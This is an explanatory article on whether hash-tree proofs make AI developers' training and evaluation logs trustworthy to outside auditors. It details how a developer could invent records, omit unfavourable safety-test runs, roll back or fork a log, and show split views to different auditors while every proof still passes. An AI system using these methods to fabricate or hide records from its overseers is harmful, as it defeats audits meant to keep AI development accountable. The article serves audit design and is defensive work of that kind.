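# Auditing AI training records when the developer controls both the data and the cryptographic proofs

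## What does an auditor check when training records come with hash-tree proofs?

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, in many small steps. At each step, the training software takes a batch of examples from a dataset and changes the weights so that the model fits those examples a little better. The developer, the organisation that runs this process, is usually the only party that sees it happen. An auditor, any outside party that checks the developer's claims about a model, therefore depends on records of which data went into each batch, which settings the developer chose, and how the finished model scored in tests.

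A developer can easily change records on its own disks. Several groups of researchers have proposed guarding against this with hash trees, a cryptographic technique that public logs of website certificates already use. The developer computes one short value from the whole log and hands it over. Later it can prove that any single record belongs to the log used to compute that value. The proof is mathematically sound, but its strength as evidence is less clear when the developer wrote the records, computed the value and generates the proof.

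### What the records contain

A training record should hold whatever another party would need to repeat the run. *OVIG* (2026) proposes that a committee replay parts of a training run, and it lists random seeds, data order, the learning-rate schedule and the numerical precision. The seed is the starting value for the software's random choices, such as how it shuffles the data, so reusing it reproduces those choices. The learning rate controls the size of each change to the weights.

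Most designs also record the state of the model during training. *SciCheck* (2026) divides a run into segments of a fixed number of steps. For each segment, the developer keeps a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the start, a list of the batches used, and the weights at the end. The starting checkpoint includes the optimizer state, the information that the update rule carries over from one step to the next. *Training Witnesses* (2026) records every step, using separate short fingerprints for weights, optimizer state and data, because a full transcript of each step would be far too long to produce or check. Checkpoints and datasets are also too large to copy into a log, so the log usually holds only their hashes.

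Evaluation records describe tests of the model. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), writes one log per task. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log records the task, the model, the time of creation, the generation settings, the token use and the aggregate results. For each test question, it also records the input, the model's output, the target answer and the score. The logs are ordinary files, and Inspect includes functions for correcting a score after the run and writing the file back. These functions are useful for honest corrections, but they also show how easy it would be to edit a score dishonestly.

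An auditor wants to know whether the developer trained on data it claims to have excluded, whether the run followed the declared settings, whether the published safety scores belong to the released model or to another checkpoint, and whether anyone has altered a record since the developer first wrote it. Hash trees directly address only the last question. For the others, the auditor still has to read the records and decide whether to believe them.

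### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the function used in most of the designs below, produces 256 bits whether the input is one word or a terabyte of weights. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different hash.

Two different inputs with the same hash form a collision. Collisions must exist, since there are more possible inputs than outputs. A hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can find one with a feasible amount of computation; for SHA-256, the best general method needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Collision resistance lets a hash serve as a commitment, so a developer that publishes the hash of a file today cannot pass off a different file as the original next year.

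The simplest way to protect a whole log is a hash chain. Each new value covers the new record and the previous value:

```
C0 = H(start || R0)
C1 = H(C0 || R1)
C2 = H(C1 || R2)   and so on
```

Here H is the hash function, the double bar joins two strings, and "start" is a fixed opening value. The last value in the chain depends on every record before it. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) explains why this fixes the sequence. If two different logs of the same length led to the same final value, their inputs to the hash function would have to differ at some position. At the last such position, the outputs would still agree, because the final values and all later inputs match. Those two inputs would be a collision, which by assumption nobody can find.

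The drawback is the work needed to check that an old record belongs to the chain. The log's operator has to supply every link between that record and the latest value, and the auditor has to check them all.

### A log of eight records

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, arranges the hashes so that an auditor can skip most of them. It hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one value remains. That value is the root. For eight records, R0 to R7, the tree looks like this:

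```
                         root
                  /                \
             h0123                  h4567
            /     \                /     \
         h01       h23          h45       h67
        /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
       h0   h1   h2   h3      h4   h5   h6   h7
       |    |    |    |       |    |    |    |
       R0   R1   R2   R3      R4   R5   R6   R7
```

*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), the specification for certificate logs, gives the exact rule. The hash of a record is H(0x00 || record), and the hash of a pair is H(0x01 || left || right). The leading byte, 0 for a record and 1 for a pair, ensures that the two kinds of input always differ.

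Suppose that R5 is an evaluation result: the model refused 940 of 1,000 harmful requests. The auditor holds the root and asks for R5. The developer returns the record, its position in the log, the number of records in the log, and an inclusion proof, which consists of the few hashes that the auditor lacks. For R5 there are three of them: h4 (the hash of R4), h67 (covering R6 and R7) and h0123 (covering R0 to R3). The auditor then recomputes the root:

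1. Hash the record: h5 = H(0x00 || R5).
2. Join it with h4 from the proof: h45 = H(0x01 || h4 || h5).
3. Join the result with h67 from the proof: h4567 = H(0x01 || h45 || h67).
4. Join that with h0123 from the proof: H(0x01 || h0123 || h4567). If this equals the root, R5 is in the log.

The record's position determines which hash goes on the left at each step. In binary, 5 is 101. The auditor reads the digits from last to first, putting the hash from the proof on the left for a 1 and on the right for a 0. This gives left, right, left, as in the steps above. The auditor doesn't need the other seven records, so the developer can keep them confidential.

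Suppose someone changes R5 to read 990 refusals instead of 940. The record's hash changes, and so do h45, h4567 and the root, which makes four of the tree's fifteen hashes. An auditor who holds the original root repeats the four steps with the false record, gets a different root, and rejects the record. The developer cannot make the false record pass by sending other hashes in the proof. If a different R5 at the same position led to the same root, two different inputs somewhere on the path would have the same hash, which is again a collision.

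This check works only if the auditor has the original root. The three hashes in the proof do not depend on R5, so they stay the same when that record is falsified. Once the developer has recomputed the four hashes on the path, the same three-hash proof fits the false record and the new root. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, an introduction to the log software Trillian, explains that if nobody has kept an earlier root, an operator can recalculate the whole tree around a tampered record without being detected. It therefore advises clients to save the roots they see. Trillian also signs each root with a private key, so the operator cannot later deny having issued it. If the log has grown since the auditor saved a root, a separate consistency proof connects the old root to the new one.

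### Proof size and logging cost

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the path. A proof needs three hashes for a log of eight records, ten for about a thousand, and about 27 for 80 million. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) compares a tree-based log with a hash chain, using a prototype log of 80 million system events. The tree-based log's complete proof for a randomly chosen event took 3,100 bytes, somewhat more than the bare path because it also ties the event to the latest version of the growing log. A hash chain would have had to send 40 million hashes on average, about 800 MB. On a single processor core, the prototype took in 1,750 events per second, or 10,500 when other machines did the signing.

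Proof size and the hashing of short entries are therefore only minor obstacles for a training log. Volume becomes a problem when a developer wants to log something about every example or hash the full weights very often. Designs for AI records differ mainly in how much they log about individual examples and how often they hash the full weights.

### Three designs for AI records

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents the lightest of the recent designs, which uses a plain hash chain. It is meant for organisations that must reconstruct their own decisions, either after an incident or to meet record-keeping duties like those in the EU AI Act. In one scenario, a bank's mortgage assistant gives a customer unsuitable advice. Months later, investigators need to know which version of the model was live, what data the bank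 had trained it on and who had approved it.

The Python library attaches to common training software and writes an entry whenever a training run starts, completes a pass through the data, runs an evaluation or saves a checkpoint. The entries include the learning rate, batch size, number of passes, seed and latest metrics. A separate entry registers each dataset with its version, origin and row count, and optionally a hash of its contents. Staff can add approvals and waivers to the same log from the command line. Each entry carries the SHA-256 hash of its own content together with the previous hash, and the chain starts with the fixed word "GENESIS".

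The checking function, verify_log, replays the log file's hash chain and reports how many events it checked and where the first mismatch occurred, if there was one. It will detect an edit to entry 40 if the stored hashes are left unchanged. But it only compares the file with itself. The opening value is public and the calculation needs no secret key, so anyone who can write to the file can alter entry 40, recompute the hashes from that point on and produce a log that passes. A log with its last ten entries cut off also passes, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signatures and outside timestamps for stronger deployments, but the prototype's chain includes neither.

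FG-Trac, which Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, describe, works at the level of the individual training example. It keeps five logs:

- a pseudonym for each person whose data the developer holds, made by hashing an identifier;
- the role of each example (training, validation or test);
- for models that combine several types of data, how much attention the model gave to each type;
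- a score that estimates how far each training example pushed the model towards or away from a given prediction;
- a general log of actions, with times and model versions.

FG-Trac hashes these entries into a Merkle tree and periodically writes the root to a blockchain, a public ledger that the developer cannot quietly overwrite. When someone with permission asks about a pseudonym, the query module fetches the matching entries with their inclusion proofs, recomputes the root, and compares it with the one on the blockchain. If the roots differ, it withholds the entries and warns of tampering.

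Chen and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images. Logging lengthened each pass through the data from 9.31 to 9.47 seconds, and 100 passes left a ledger of about 1.2 GB. With a more complex model and two sets of brain scans, logging made training take 2.5 to 2.9 times as long. They could retrieve the history of every image and every patient, and the recomputed roots always matched. This was a fair test of whether the system works, but it didn't involve a dishonest operator, since the researchers ran the pipeline themselves and had no reason to cheat. They write that verification requires no trust in the operator, which is true of comparing the roots, but they add in their conclusion that FG-Trac does not deal with operators who bypass or suppress logging before the root reaches the blockchain.

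The third design comes from *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on pricing training data. To give buyers and sellers an audit trail from the data to the finished model, its training ledger combines a Merkle tree with a hash chain. Before training, the developer computes a Merkle root over the identifiers of all training documents and commits to the initial weights. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, the developer adds an entry to the hash chain with the step number, the identifiers of the documents in that batch, the current test metrics and a commitment to the new weights.

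A commitment to the weights includes a random number so that an outsider cannot confirm a guess about the weights by hashing it. The developer rounds the weights to eight decimal places before hashing them, because tiny numerical differences would otherwise produce unrelated hashes. A root over document identifiers commits the developer only to the list of identifiers. Unless each identifier is a hash of the document's text, the developer can change the text without changing the root.

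The auditor's check of this ledger has four parts:

1. Recompute the dataset root from the document identifiers.
2. Replay the hash chain from the initial commitment to the last entry.
3. Confirm that the first and last commitments match the expected initial weights and the model that the developer presents.
4. Confirm that the reported metrics and valuations agree with the entries.

This requires more of the developer than verify_log does, since it ties the ledger to a model. Xu and colleagues state that the ledger establishes the integrity of the record but does not prove that the training or the valuation was computed correctly. Their experiments test the pricing method, with a very small classifier and twelve training examples per subject area, so they provide no evidence of how the ledger would perform with a large model.

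### When the developer runs the server

The older logging systems that these designs borrow from divide the work among several parties. In Crosby and Wallach's model, clients produce the events, an untrusted logger stores them and signs the roots, and auditors query the logger. The design tolerates a dishonest logger, but clients must behave correctly when they submit an event, and Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could insert garbage. Certificate logs divide the work in a similar way. Certification authorities and other outside parties submit certificates, and website owners can search the log for certificates they never requested.

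In a training run, the developer's software produces the events and the developer's server stores them, so the developer is both the client that Crosby and Wallach had to trust and the logger they did not trust.

In a simple case, an auditor connects to a server run by the developer and requests R5. The server returns the record with its 940 refusals, its position, the size of the log, the three hashes and a signed root. The auditor verifies the signature, follows the four steps and gets the same root that the server supplied. The auditor has no earlier root, no copy of the training data, no access to the machines that ran the test, and nobody else to ask.

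## What does a valid proof show when the developer wrote both the records and the root?

The matching root shows that R5 belongs to the log the developer committed to. But the developer could have made up all eight records that morning. It would then hash the invented records, build the tree by the standard rule, sign the root and answer every query with a correct proof. All the checks would pass without the developer having to find a collision or break any other part of the cryptography.

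### Why no check separates a true log from an invented one

Two developers can present the same log even if only one of them did the training it describes. The first trained a model, and its software wrote each record as the event happened. The second did something else and typed the records in afterwards. The same software then computes the same hashes and root from both sets of records, so the two servers answer any auditor's request with the same records and proofs. The signatures differ because each developer has its own key, but a signature only identifies who issued the root.

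The auditor can apply any test to these messages. It can be as elaborate as the auditor likes, with random choices and follow-up questions, as long as it uses nothing except what the developer sends. Since the messages are the same in both cases, the following holds for any log L that an honest developer could have produced:

```
P(test accepts | L is true) = P(test accepts | L is invented)
```

This is an indistinguishability argument, which says that two situations that look identical to an observer must get the same verdict. A test that rejects an invented log nine times in ten also rejects an honest one nine times in ten. A longer hash or a faster computer doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on limits to hash length or computing power. An auditor who downloads the whole log and rebuilds the tree still can't tell the two developers apart.

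Suppose the auditor has read the log and thinks there is a one in ten chance that the developer invented it. The proofs would certainly be valid either way, so checking them leaves the estimate at one in ten.

Research on networks of computers with different owners has reached a similar limit. A Byzantine fault is one where a machine may behave in any way, including sending false information. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* defines a machine as detectably faulty if correct machines observe it doing something that a correct machine could not have done. Its example of a fault outside this definition is a storage machine that falsely reports a full disk, because other machines cannot check the report without knowing what is on the disk. *The Fault Detection Problem* (2009) divides all faults into four classes and shows that only two can be detected: sending messages that a correct machine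 would not send, and failing to send messages that a correct machine would. A developer with an invented log commits neither fault, because it answers every query as an honest developer with the same log would.

The argument no longer applies if the invented log contains something that no honest log could. For example, an evaluation record might report 940 refusals in 1,000 requests while the detailed results show only 700. An auditor who reads both will notice, so a careful developer would also change 240 of the detailed results. The easiest way to produce a false log is probably to edit a real one slightly, so requiring more detail makes lying more work but doesn't rule it out.

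The argument also fails once the auditor has evidence that the developer did not write, such as the outputs from running the released model on the same 1,000 requests.

### One false record and one missing record

Suppose the model really refused 700 of the 1,000 harmful requests, and the developer writes 940 in R5 before it builds the tree. The auditor's four steps still lead from the false record to the root, because the developer computed the root from that record.

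Saving an early root would not help here. The developer never computed a root over the true figure, so the auditor has nothing to compare.

Now suppose that R5 is true but the developer produced nine records. Between R4 and R5, it ran the same test on the same model with slightly different wording, and the model refused only 610 requests. The developer leaves this result out, numbers the remaining records from 0 to 7 and builds the tree. The server reports a log of eight records, which matches the tree. The auditor can request all eight and recompute all fifteen hashes without finding a gap, because the developer numbered the records after omitting one.

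Every record in this second log is true, but the log can be incomplete. A developer could run a safety test five times and log only the best result.

An auditor can detect some omissions. If each batch record carries its step number and the developer claims a run of 10,000 steps, the auditor can see that steps 400 to 499 are missing, and the developer would have to invent records to fill the gap. But no rule sets how many evaluations or abandoned training runs there should be, so the developer can leave those records out before commitment without creating a gap.

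### Who has to be honest for each guarantee to work

Computer scientists developed these data structures for situations where someone other than the server knows what the data should be. *Authenticated Data Structures* (Tamassia, 2003) describes three parties: a source that holds the original data, a responder that answers questions about it, and a user who asks them. In the paper's stock quote example, the New York Stock Exchange is the source, a brokerage's website is the responder, and an investor is the user. The exchange signs a time-stamped statement about the current version of the data. The brokerage sends each quote with this signed statement and a proof that the quote agrees with it.

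The investor trusts the exchange but not the brokerage, so the brokerage can run its servers anywhere without special physical security. The proof shows that the brokerage is repeating what the exchange published. It would not reveal false prices published by the exchange, which the model assumes is honest. In a self-run training log, the developer is both the exchange and the brokerage, so a valid proof shows only that the developer is repeating what it published.

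In a simpler arrangement with only two parties, a client stores its files with a cloud provider and keeps a short commitment to them. When the client retrieves a file, the proof shows whether the provider has returned what the client stored. The client can judge this because it made the commitment itself. An auditor who receives a root from the developer did not make that commitment and has never seen the original files.

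*Improving Authenticated Dynamic Dictionaries, with Applications to Cryptocurrencies* (Reyzin, Meshkov and colleagues, 2017) also describes a two-party model, but one with no trusted owner. Provers hold a full table of account balances, while verifiers hold only a 32-byte commitment to it. For each payment, a prover supplies a proof that lets the verifiers compute the next commitment themselves. The model assumes that the verifier starts with the correct commitment, for instance by following the table from its empty state, and that the two sides agree on which operations to carry out. Verifiers separately determine whether a payment is legitimate, through steps such as checking the payer's signature.

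An auditor could follow a training log in the same way, from an empty tree through every addition, and verify that each new root covers the old records plus one more. But an instruction such as "add an evaluation result of 940 refusals" has no payer's signature, and only the developer can confirm that this is the right record to add.

Crosby and Wallach's setting is closer to an AI auditor's, because the logger is the sole author of the log and nobody trusts it. They contrast this with earlier hash trees, where users relied on the author's signature. Their central guarantee, historical consistency, is that if a valid proof connects two commitments the logger issued at different times, every record in their shared past must be the same under both. This exposes a dishonest logger only if at least one auditor is incorruptible and the clients who submit events immediately pass the signed commitments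 on to auditors.

If a client and the logger later collude to change an event, auditors can detect the change because they already hold a commitment to the original. But a developer that is both client and logger can record a false event before anyone outside receives a commitment.

### Five trust models and three definitions of security

*SoK*, a study by Malvai, Falzon and colleagues for the 2026 NDSS security conference, organises more than 30 designs for authenticated dictionaries. An authenticated dictionary is a table of labels and values whose server can prove each entry against a short commitment. A messaging service might use one to map usernames to encryption keys. In a training log, the label could be "evaluation 5" and the value the record.

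The study assigns five main roles. The server stores the table, clients query it, and a data source supplies the original entries. Auditors check that the server follows the rules when it updates the table, and a public bulletin board gives everyone the same commitments. Some systems also have monitors, who look for entries whose content is wrong. These auditors need no knowledge of the application and can produce cryptographic evidence of misbehaviour, while monitors need to know what an entry should be and can usually only raise an alarm. An outside auditor of an AI developer would have to do the work of both an auditor and a monitor.

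Malvai and colleagues sort the designs into five trust models according to who plays which role:

| Trust model | Who knows what the entries should be | Example | Fit with a self-run training log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private outsourced storage | The client, who owns the data | Encrypted backups with a cloud provider | Poor, because the auditor does not own the records |
| Public outsourced storage | A trusted source, which signs the data for other people to query | Medical records that several hospitals consult | Only if the auditor already trusts the developer |
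| Self-sovereign | Each client, for the entries that it signs | Keybase, a messaging and file-sharing service | Possible for records that outsiders sign, such as a supplier's list of documents |
| Audited transparency | No single party; clients check their own entries and auditors check the updates | WhatsApp's directory of encryption keys | Closest, but no outsider knows the correct entries |
| Transparency | No single party; clients do all the checking | No deployment found | Similar, but without separate auditors |

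Audited transparency fits best because it treats the server as untrustworthy and has outsiders check its updates, but the fit is incomplete. A WhatsApp user's phone creates the encryption key, so the user can notice if the server lists a different one in the directory. Malvai and colleagues point out, however, that third parties can't tell such a complaint from a false accusation. With an evaluation record, no outsider has independent knowledge of what the record should contain. If a server without a trusted source shows everyone the same malicious update, no cryptographic check can establish that the update was malicious.

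A design in which a trusted source signs every entry offers stronger guarantees, but it doesn't solve this problem if the developer is the trusted source. Under the study's definition of this kind of trust, anything the trusted source signs counts as correct, so an auditor who gives the developer that role assumes what the audit should test. Malvai and colleagues also note that a design for a trusted source cannot be reused unchanged in a setting without one.

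The study reduces the many security claims in this literature to three definitions. The weakest is value binding. Leaving out the parts that deal with updates, it requires that no attacker with feasible computing power can produce the following, except with negligible probability:

```
value1 ≠ value2
Verify(root, label, value1, proof1) = accept
Verify(root, label, value2, proof2) = accept
```

Under value binding, the developer can't show 940 refusals to one auditor and 990 to another under the same root and label. The formula compares the two values only with each other, not with the number of refusals that really occurred, so a log with a false 940 still satisfies it.

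History binding extends this over time. If one person checks a label's history across several versions of the table and another looks up the label in one of those versions, both must get the same value for that version. Without this property, a server could alternate between false and true values from one version to the next, and people who checked only the versions with the true value would never see the false one. The definition assumes that everybody receives the same sequence of commitments from the bulletin board. An auditor who gets a single root from the developer's server does not yet have that assurance.

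Read-write consistency is the strongest definition and implies the other two. It applies when a party with the right to write an entry checks that the server has recorded it. Later readers must then get that value or a newer one from an equally valid update. This would be valuable if, say, an independent laboratory signed the evaluation results. If the developer is the writer, it guarantees only that the auditor reads what the developer last wrote, even if that is a false 940.

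### Four properties of a trustworthy record

An auditor who wants to rely on a training log needs it to have four properties:

- **Integrity since commitment:** the records are the same as when the developer fixed the root.
- **Completeness:** the log contains every event that it should contain.
- **Truth at entry:** each record matched what had happened when the developer wrote it.
- **Correct computation:** the recorded data and settings really do turn the recorded starting weights into the recorded final weights.

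A valid hash tree proof shows that the records have not changed since the developer committed to the root, provided that the auditor holds the root from that time. If the auditor received the root today, the proof cannot rule out edits that the developer made yesterday.

A hash tree protects a log's completeness only after the developer commits to the log, because removing a record would then change the root. Some trees can also prove that an entry is absent, but this doesn't prove a developer's claim that it excluded a copyrighted book from its training data, since the developer could have trained on the book and left it off the log. Reyzin and colleagues describe two ways to prove absence, both of which sort the entries by label. In one, the prover shows two neighbouring entries whose labels fall on either side of the missing one. In the other, each entry also contains the label of the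 next, so a single entry is enough to show that nothing lies between them.

A hash tree gives no evidence that a record was true when it was entered. The hash function accepts any string of bits, so it works equally well on 700 and 940.

A valid proof also does not show that the training was computed as logged, which is a separate question from whether each record is true. A log might name two genuine checkpoints and a genuine set of batches, even though the second checkpoint came from a different run. Each file exists and has the stated hash, but those batches did not produce that checkpoint. Repeating the training could reveal the mismatch. However, every logged step might be reproducible even if the developer left out five other runs, including one on data it had promised not to use.

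### What the AI logging papers claim

The claims made for the two recent designs that use Merkle trees are accurate about integrity but easy to read too broadly. Chen and colleagues write that once FG-Trac has put a root on the blockchain, "no participant, including the developer, can overwrite it without leaving a trace". This is true as long as the blockchain is secure, but it applies only to the root after anchoring. By then, the developer's software has already written the records.

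In Chen and colleagues' demonstration, a query for the pseudonym of a participant in a brain-scan study returned the person's role in training, the times of the logged events and the last pass in which the model used the scan. It also listed the estimated influence on other participants, positive for 22 and negative for 36, with a Merkle proof for each entry. Chen and colleagues present this as a way for individuals to verify how a model used their data. It works if the operator is honest, but a dishonest one could train on the scan, log its role as "test" and return an equally valid proof.

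The answer to such a query may also be incomplete. The system is meant to return every entry for the pseudonym, but each inclusion proof covers only an entry that the server returns. If the server withholds one, the proofs for the others still lead to the anchored root. To know whether any are missing, the participant would need the whole log or a proof that no other entries exist. Chen and colleagues suggest secure hardware as a defense against operators who suppress logging in the first place.

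Xu and colleagues write that the Merkle root "cryptographically binds the trainer to the exact dataset used". This overstates what the root proves, although they do not claim that their ledger verifies the computation. The root binds the trainer to the dataset, or the list of identifiers, that the trainer submitted. It does not show whether the trainer used that dataset, because the record could have been false when it was entered.

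A developer can construct a false ledger that passes all four checks. It commits honestly to the initial weights and to the finished model. For each step in between, it writes a plausible list of document identifiers, a plausible test score, and 256 random bits in place of the commitment to that step's weights. The random bits look just like a hash. The developer then computes the hash chain over these entries. The identifiers lead to the dataset root, the chain replays correctly, the first and last commitments match the weights, and the scores agree with the entries. None of the checks opens a commitment from the middle of the run, so the auditor has no reason to object.

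### What early commitment does achieve

A developer that recorded random bits in place of hashes of its weights would fail the audit as soon as an auditor asked to see the weights behind one of them. It would have to find weights that hash to a value it had already fixed, which is infeasible. Commitments are useful to an auditor because they force the developer to fix its account of the training before it knows which parts the auditor will examine.

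Without a root, a developer could write each record on request. It could invent R5 when the auditor asks about safety tests, and a week later write an R2 that agrees with it. If the auditor already holds the root, all eight records must exist and be consistent with each other before the first question. But a developer that sends the root with its answer could still write the records after hearing the question.

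A prior commitment also lets the auditor usefully check a sample instead of the entire run. The auditor can choose a few records at random, request the files behind their hashes and examine those in detail. The developer can't move false records out of the sample, because it fixed their positions before the auditor chose the sample. The auditor's chance of finding a false record depends on how many there are and on what the detailed examination can detect.

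Signed commitments also tie later changes to the developer. If a developer signs a root over one version of R5 and later presents another version for the same place in the log, the auditor can show the contradiction to a court or regulator. *PeerReview*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, applies this principle to computers under different owners. Each machine keeps a secure record of the messages it sends and receives. If a fault affects a correct machine, the system eventually detects it and ties it irrefutably to the machine at fault, while correct machines can always defend themselves against false accusations. Signed commitments would likewise help an honest AI developer defend itself if somebody accused it of rewriting its logs. But most events in a training run take place entirely within the developer's systems, so they don't involve a separate sender and receiver as messages between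 machines do.

Even a false record becomes more useful to an auditor once the developer has signed a root over it. Suppose the signed record lists 940 refusals, and a former employee produces the original test output, which shows 700. The developer can no longer claim that it always reported 700, or that 940 came from an unofficial draft.

Commitments are most valuable against a developer that recorded data honestly and later had a reason to change it. Crosby and Wallach discuss this case as forward integrity, in which the system protects everything a logger recorded before it stopped behaving correctly. For example, engineers might record 700 refusals in March and send the root to a regulator. In June, after the model has caused harm, a manager wants to change the record to 940, but the changed record would not match the March root. This may well be a common form of misconduct, since people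 often don't know in advance which record will embarrass them. If the developer had intended to deceive from the start, it would have written 940 in March. The root would then commit the developer to that figure, and the auditor would need evidence from outside the log to discover that it was false.

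## Can the developer rewrite the log or show different versions to different auditors?

The manager who tried in June to change 700 refusals to 940 failed because a regulator still held the March root, but the developer could have shown the altered log to everyone else. Detecting a change depends on which roots outsiders hold and whether they compare them.

Two roots over the same number of records must be equal, so they are easy to compare. But a training log keeps growing, so an auditor who saved a root last month will get a different one today even from an honest developer. The auditor then needs a consistency proof to check that the developer only added new records and didn't change the old ones.

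### From three records to seven

Crosby and Wallach explain the proof with a log of three events that grows to seven. The old root covers R0 to R2 and the new one covers R0 to R6. Their tree has room for eight records, and a fixed blank value (□ below) fills every branch that is still empty. The auditor holds the two roots and has seen none of the records. The developer sends five hashes, h01, h2, h3, h45 and h6, and the auditor uses them to calculate both roots:

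```
old root = H( H( h01 || H(h2 || □)  ) || □ )
new root = H( H( h01 || H(h2 || h3) ) || H( h45 || H(h6 || □) ) )
```

If both results match the roots the auditor holds, the developer has only added records to the log. The hashes h01 and h2 appear in both lines, and together they fix the three oldest records. If the developer had changed R1 after issuing the old root, it would need a single value for h01 that leads to the old root in the first line and the new root in the second, which would require finding a hash collision. After a successful check, the auditor can discard the old root, because the new one fixes everything the old one did.

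Historical consistency, the central guarantee of their design, puts this in general form. Cj is the root issued when record j was the latest, and Ck is a root issued at the same time or later:

```
if    a valid consistency proof connects Cj and Ck
and   a valid inclusion proof places X at position i under Cj   (i ≤ j)
and   a valid inclusion proof places Y at position i under Ck
then  X = Y
```

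The first condition matters most, because the property doesn't protect against two roots that nobody has tried to connect. Crosby and Wallach therefore require auditors to check every commitment the logger issues, in addition to assuming an incorruptible auditor. Auditors can share this work, but if the logger knows that a commitment will go unchecked, it can tamper with the records the commitment covers. A training log has no outside clients to pass commitments on, so outsiders see only the roots the developer chooses to send them.

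### What an auditor needs to notice each attack

The developer's simplest attack is to rewrite the log before the auditor's first visit. The auditor can't detect this without a root that someone else received before the rewrite and kept, along with good evidence of when they received it.

In a rollback, the developer restores an older state of the log. Suppose the log has eight records and the last three are embarrassing. The developer goes back to the version with R0 to R4, whose root it signed honestly weeks earlier. The old signature and proofs are still valid. An auditor who holds the eight-record root will see that the log has shrunk, but one whose last root covers five records or fewer will not. A date inside the signed root helps only if the auditor knows how often the developer should issue new roots.

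If the model is still training, a log that stays at five records would soon look odd, so the developer might add a new R5, R6 and R7 to the restored version. This creates a fork, which is two histories with a common beginning. An auditor can detect the fork only if they hold a root from the abandoned branch that covers at least the old R5. The developer can't produce a valid consistency proof between that root and the new branch.

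The developer can also keep both branches going and show them to different people. This is a split view:

```
                  R5  (700 refusals) --- R6  --- R7     for the insurer
                /
R0 --- ... --- R4
                \
                  R5' (940 refusals) --- R6' --- R7'    for the regulator
```

In this example, the insurer already has the original test output, so the developer has to show it the true figure. The regulator has no such evidence, so the developer can show it a false one. A single false log must agree with everything that any auditor knows from other sources, but a split view lets the developer fit a separate log to what each auditor knows. Both auditors can request proofs for years, and every proof will pass because the developer only adds entries to each branch. The regulator can discover the fork only by obtaining a root that the insurer received.

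Finally, the developer can delay or withhold recent records. This doesn't contradict any earlier root, because a root only fixes records already in the log. The auditor can notice a missing record only if they know it is due.

In Certificate Transparency, the system of public certificate logs that browsers such as Chrome rely on, anyone who submits a certificate receives a signed promise that the log will include it within a set time, the maximum merge delay (MMD). The promise, together with a root signed after that deadline that doesn't cover the certificate, is evidence of a breach. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service for these logs, documented a breach at the Chinese company TrustAsia in *TrustAsia CT2025A and CT2025B MMD Violations* (2025). One log accepted an entry early on 13 July 2025 and had still not included it in a root that it signed almost 44 hours later.

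In a training run, no outsider submits records, so no outsider holds a promise that a record will be logged. An auditor could instead agree with the developer on a schedule for new roots, such as every day or every 1,000 steps. A missing root would then be a breach. The schedule would not expose a record that the developer leaves out of every root.

### One careful auditor is not enough

An auditor who keeps the last root and demands a consistency proof from it to each new one will catch any later attempt to alter, remove or reorder the logged records. Each proof ties the old records to the next root, so the records under the first root are still fixed at the hundredth.

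But this chain of proofs connects only the roots that this auditor has seen. If the developer shows a fork to someone else, this auditor receives exactly the same messages as if there were no fork, so no test on those messages can reveal it. For the same reason, no test on a developer's own messages can expose a well-made invented log.

SUNDR, a network file system that stores data on untrusted servers, offers a guarantee designed around this limit, called fork consistency. A server can hide one user's change from another, but it must then never show either user the other's later changes. If it does, that user can detect the fraud, because users sign each change together with version numbers that record which changes they have seen from everyone else. Suppose the server hides Ann's fifth change from Bob. Bob's next signature covers only four of her changes, while Ann's latest signature doesn't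 cover his new one. Neither signed state includes the other, which can't happen if the server puts all changes in one order.

Crosby and Wallach point out that SUNDR relies on trusted clients to sign the updates. Auditors of a training log don't write to it, so they would never see each other's changes. But they could arrange to add notes to it. Every Monday, for example, each auditor could sign the latest root it has seen, and the developer would have to add these signed notes to the log. A note containing a root from another branch would expose the fork, and a missing note would prompt questions.

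Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, give a formal account of what the hash trees in these logs guarantee. They define four properties and prove that Certificate Transparency has them all:

- A malicious logger cannot present two different sets of entries for the same root.
- It cannot prove that an entry is under a root while presenting a full set of entries for that root that lacks it.
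- It cannot connect two roots with a valid consistency proof if the older entries are not the beginning of the newer ones.
- A malicious monitor cannot frame an honest logger for leaving out a promised entry that it did include.

The proofs reduce all four to collision resistance, and the fourth also needs unforgeable signatures. Dowling and colleagues also remove the assumption in Crosby's earlier proofs that the logger computes each root from actual entries. This matters for a self-run log because a dishonest developer can send any 256 bits and call them a root.

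None of the four properties prevents a logger from signing two unrelated roots and showing them to different people. Parties who hold the same root can be sure they see the same log, but they need some other way to check that their roots match. Dowling and colleagues also leave out threats in which someone fails to act, such as a monitor that sees a problem and doesn't report it. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of RFC 9162 from the internet's main standards body, says that clients must treat each log as a trusted third party, because a log that shows inconsistent views can get around the auditing.

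### Comparing roots by gossip or in public

The most direct way to detect different versions of the log is for auditors to exchange the signed roots they receive, which the literature calls gossip. If two signed roots for the same log size differ, the signatures prove to anyone that the developer signed two histories. If the sizes differ, the auditors ask the developer for a consistency proof, which shows that the larger log extends the smaller one. A developer that has shown them conflicting logs can't supply this proof, but it may delay by claiming that its server is down.

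Gossip among ordinary internet users has performed poorly in simulations. *Consistency-or-Die*, by Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues, reviews two of them. The first used real traffic patterns and assumed that 0.1% of parties take part. After 24 hours, only 11% of users held a recent signed root. The second assumed that everybody takes part. After 20 rounds, the latest root had reached all users, but the chance of detecting a split view was only 40%. The paper adds that gossip usually reveals an attack after it has happened, and that it needs a channel the log's operator doesn't control.

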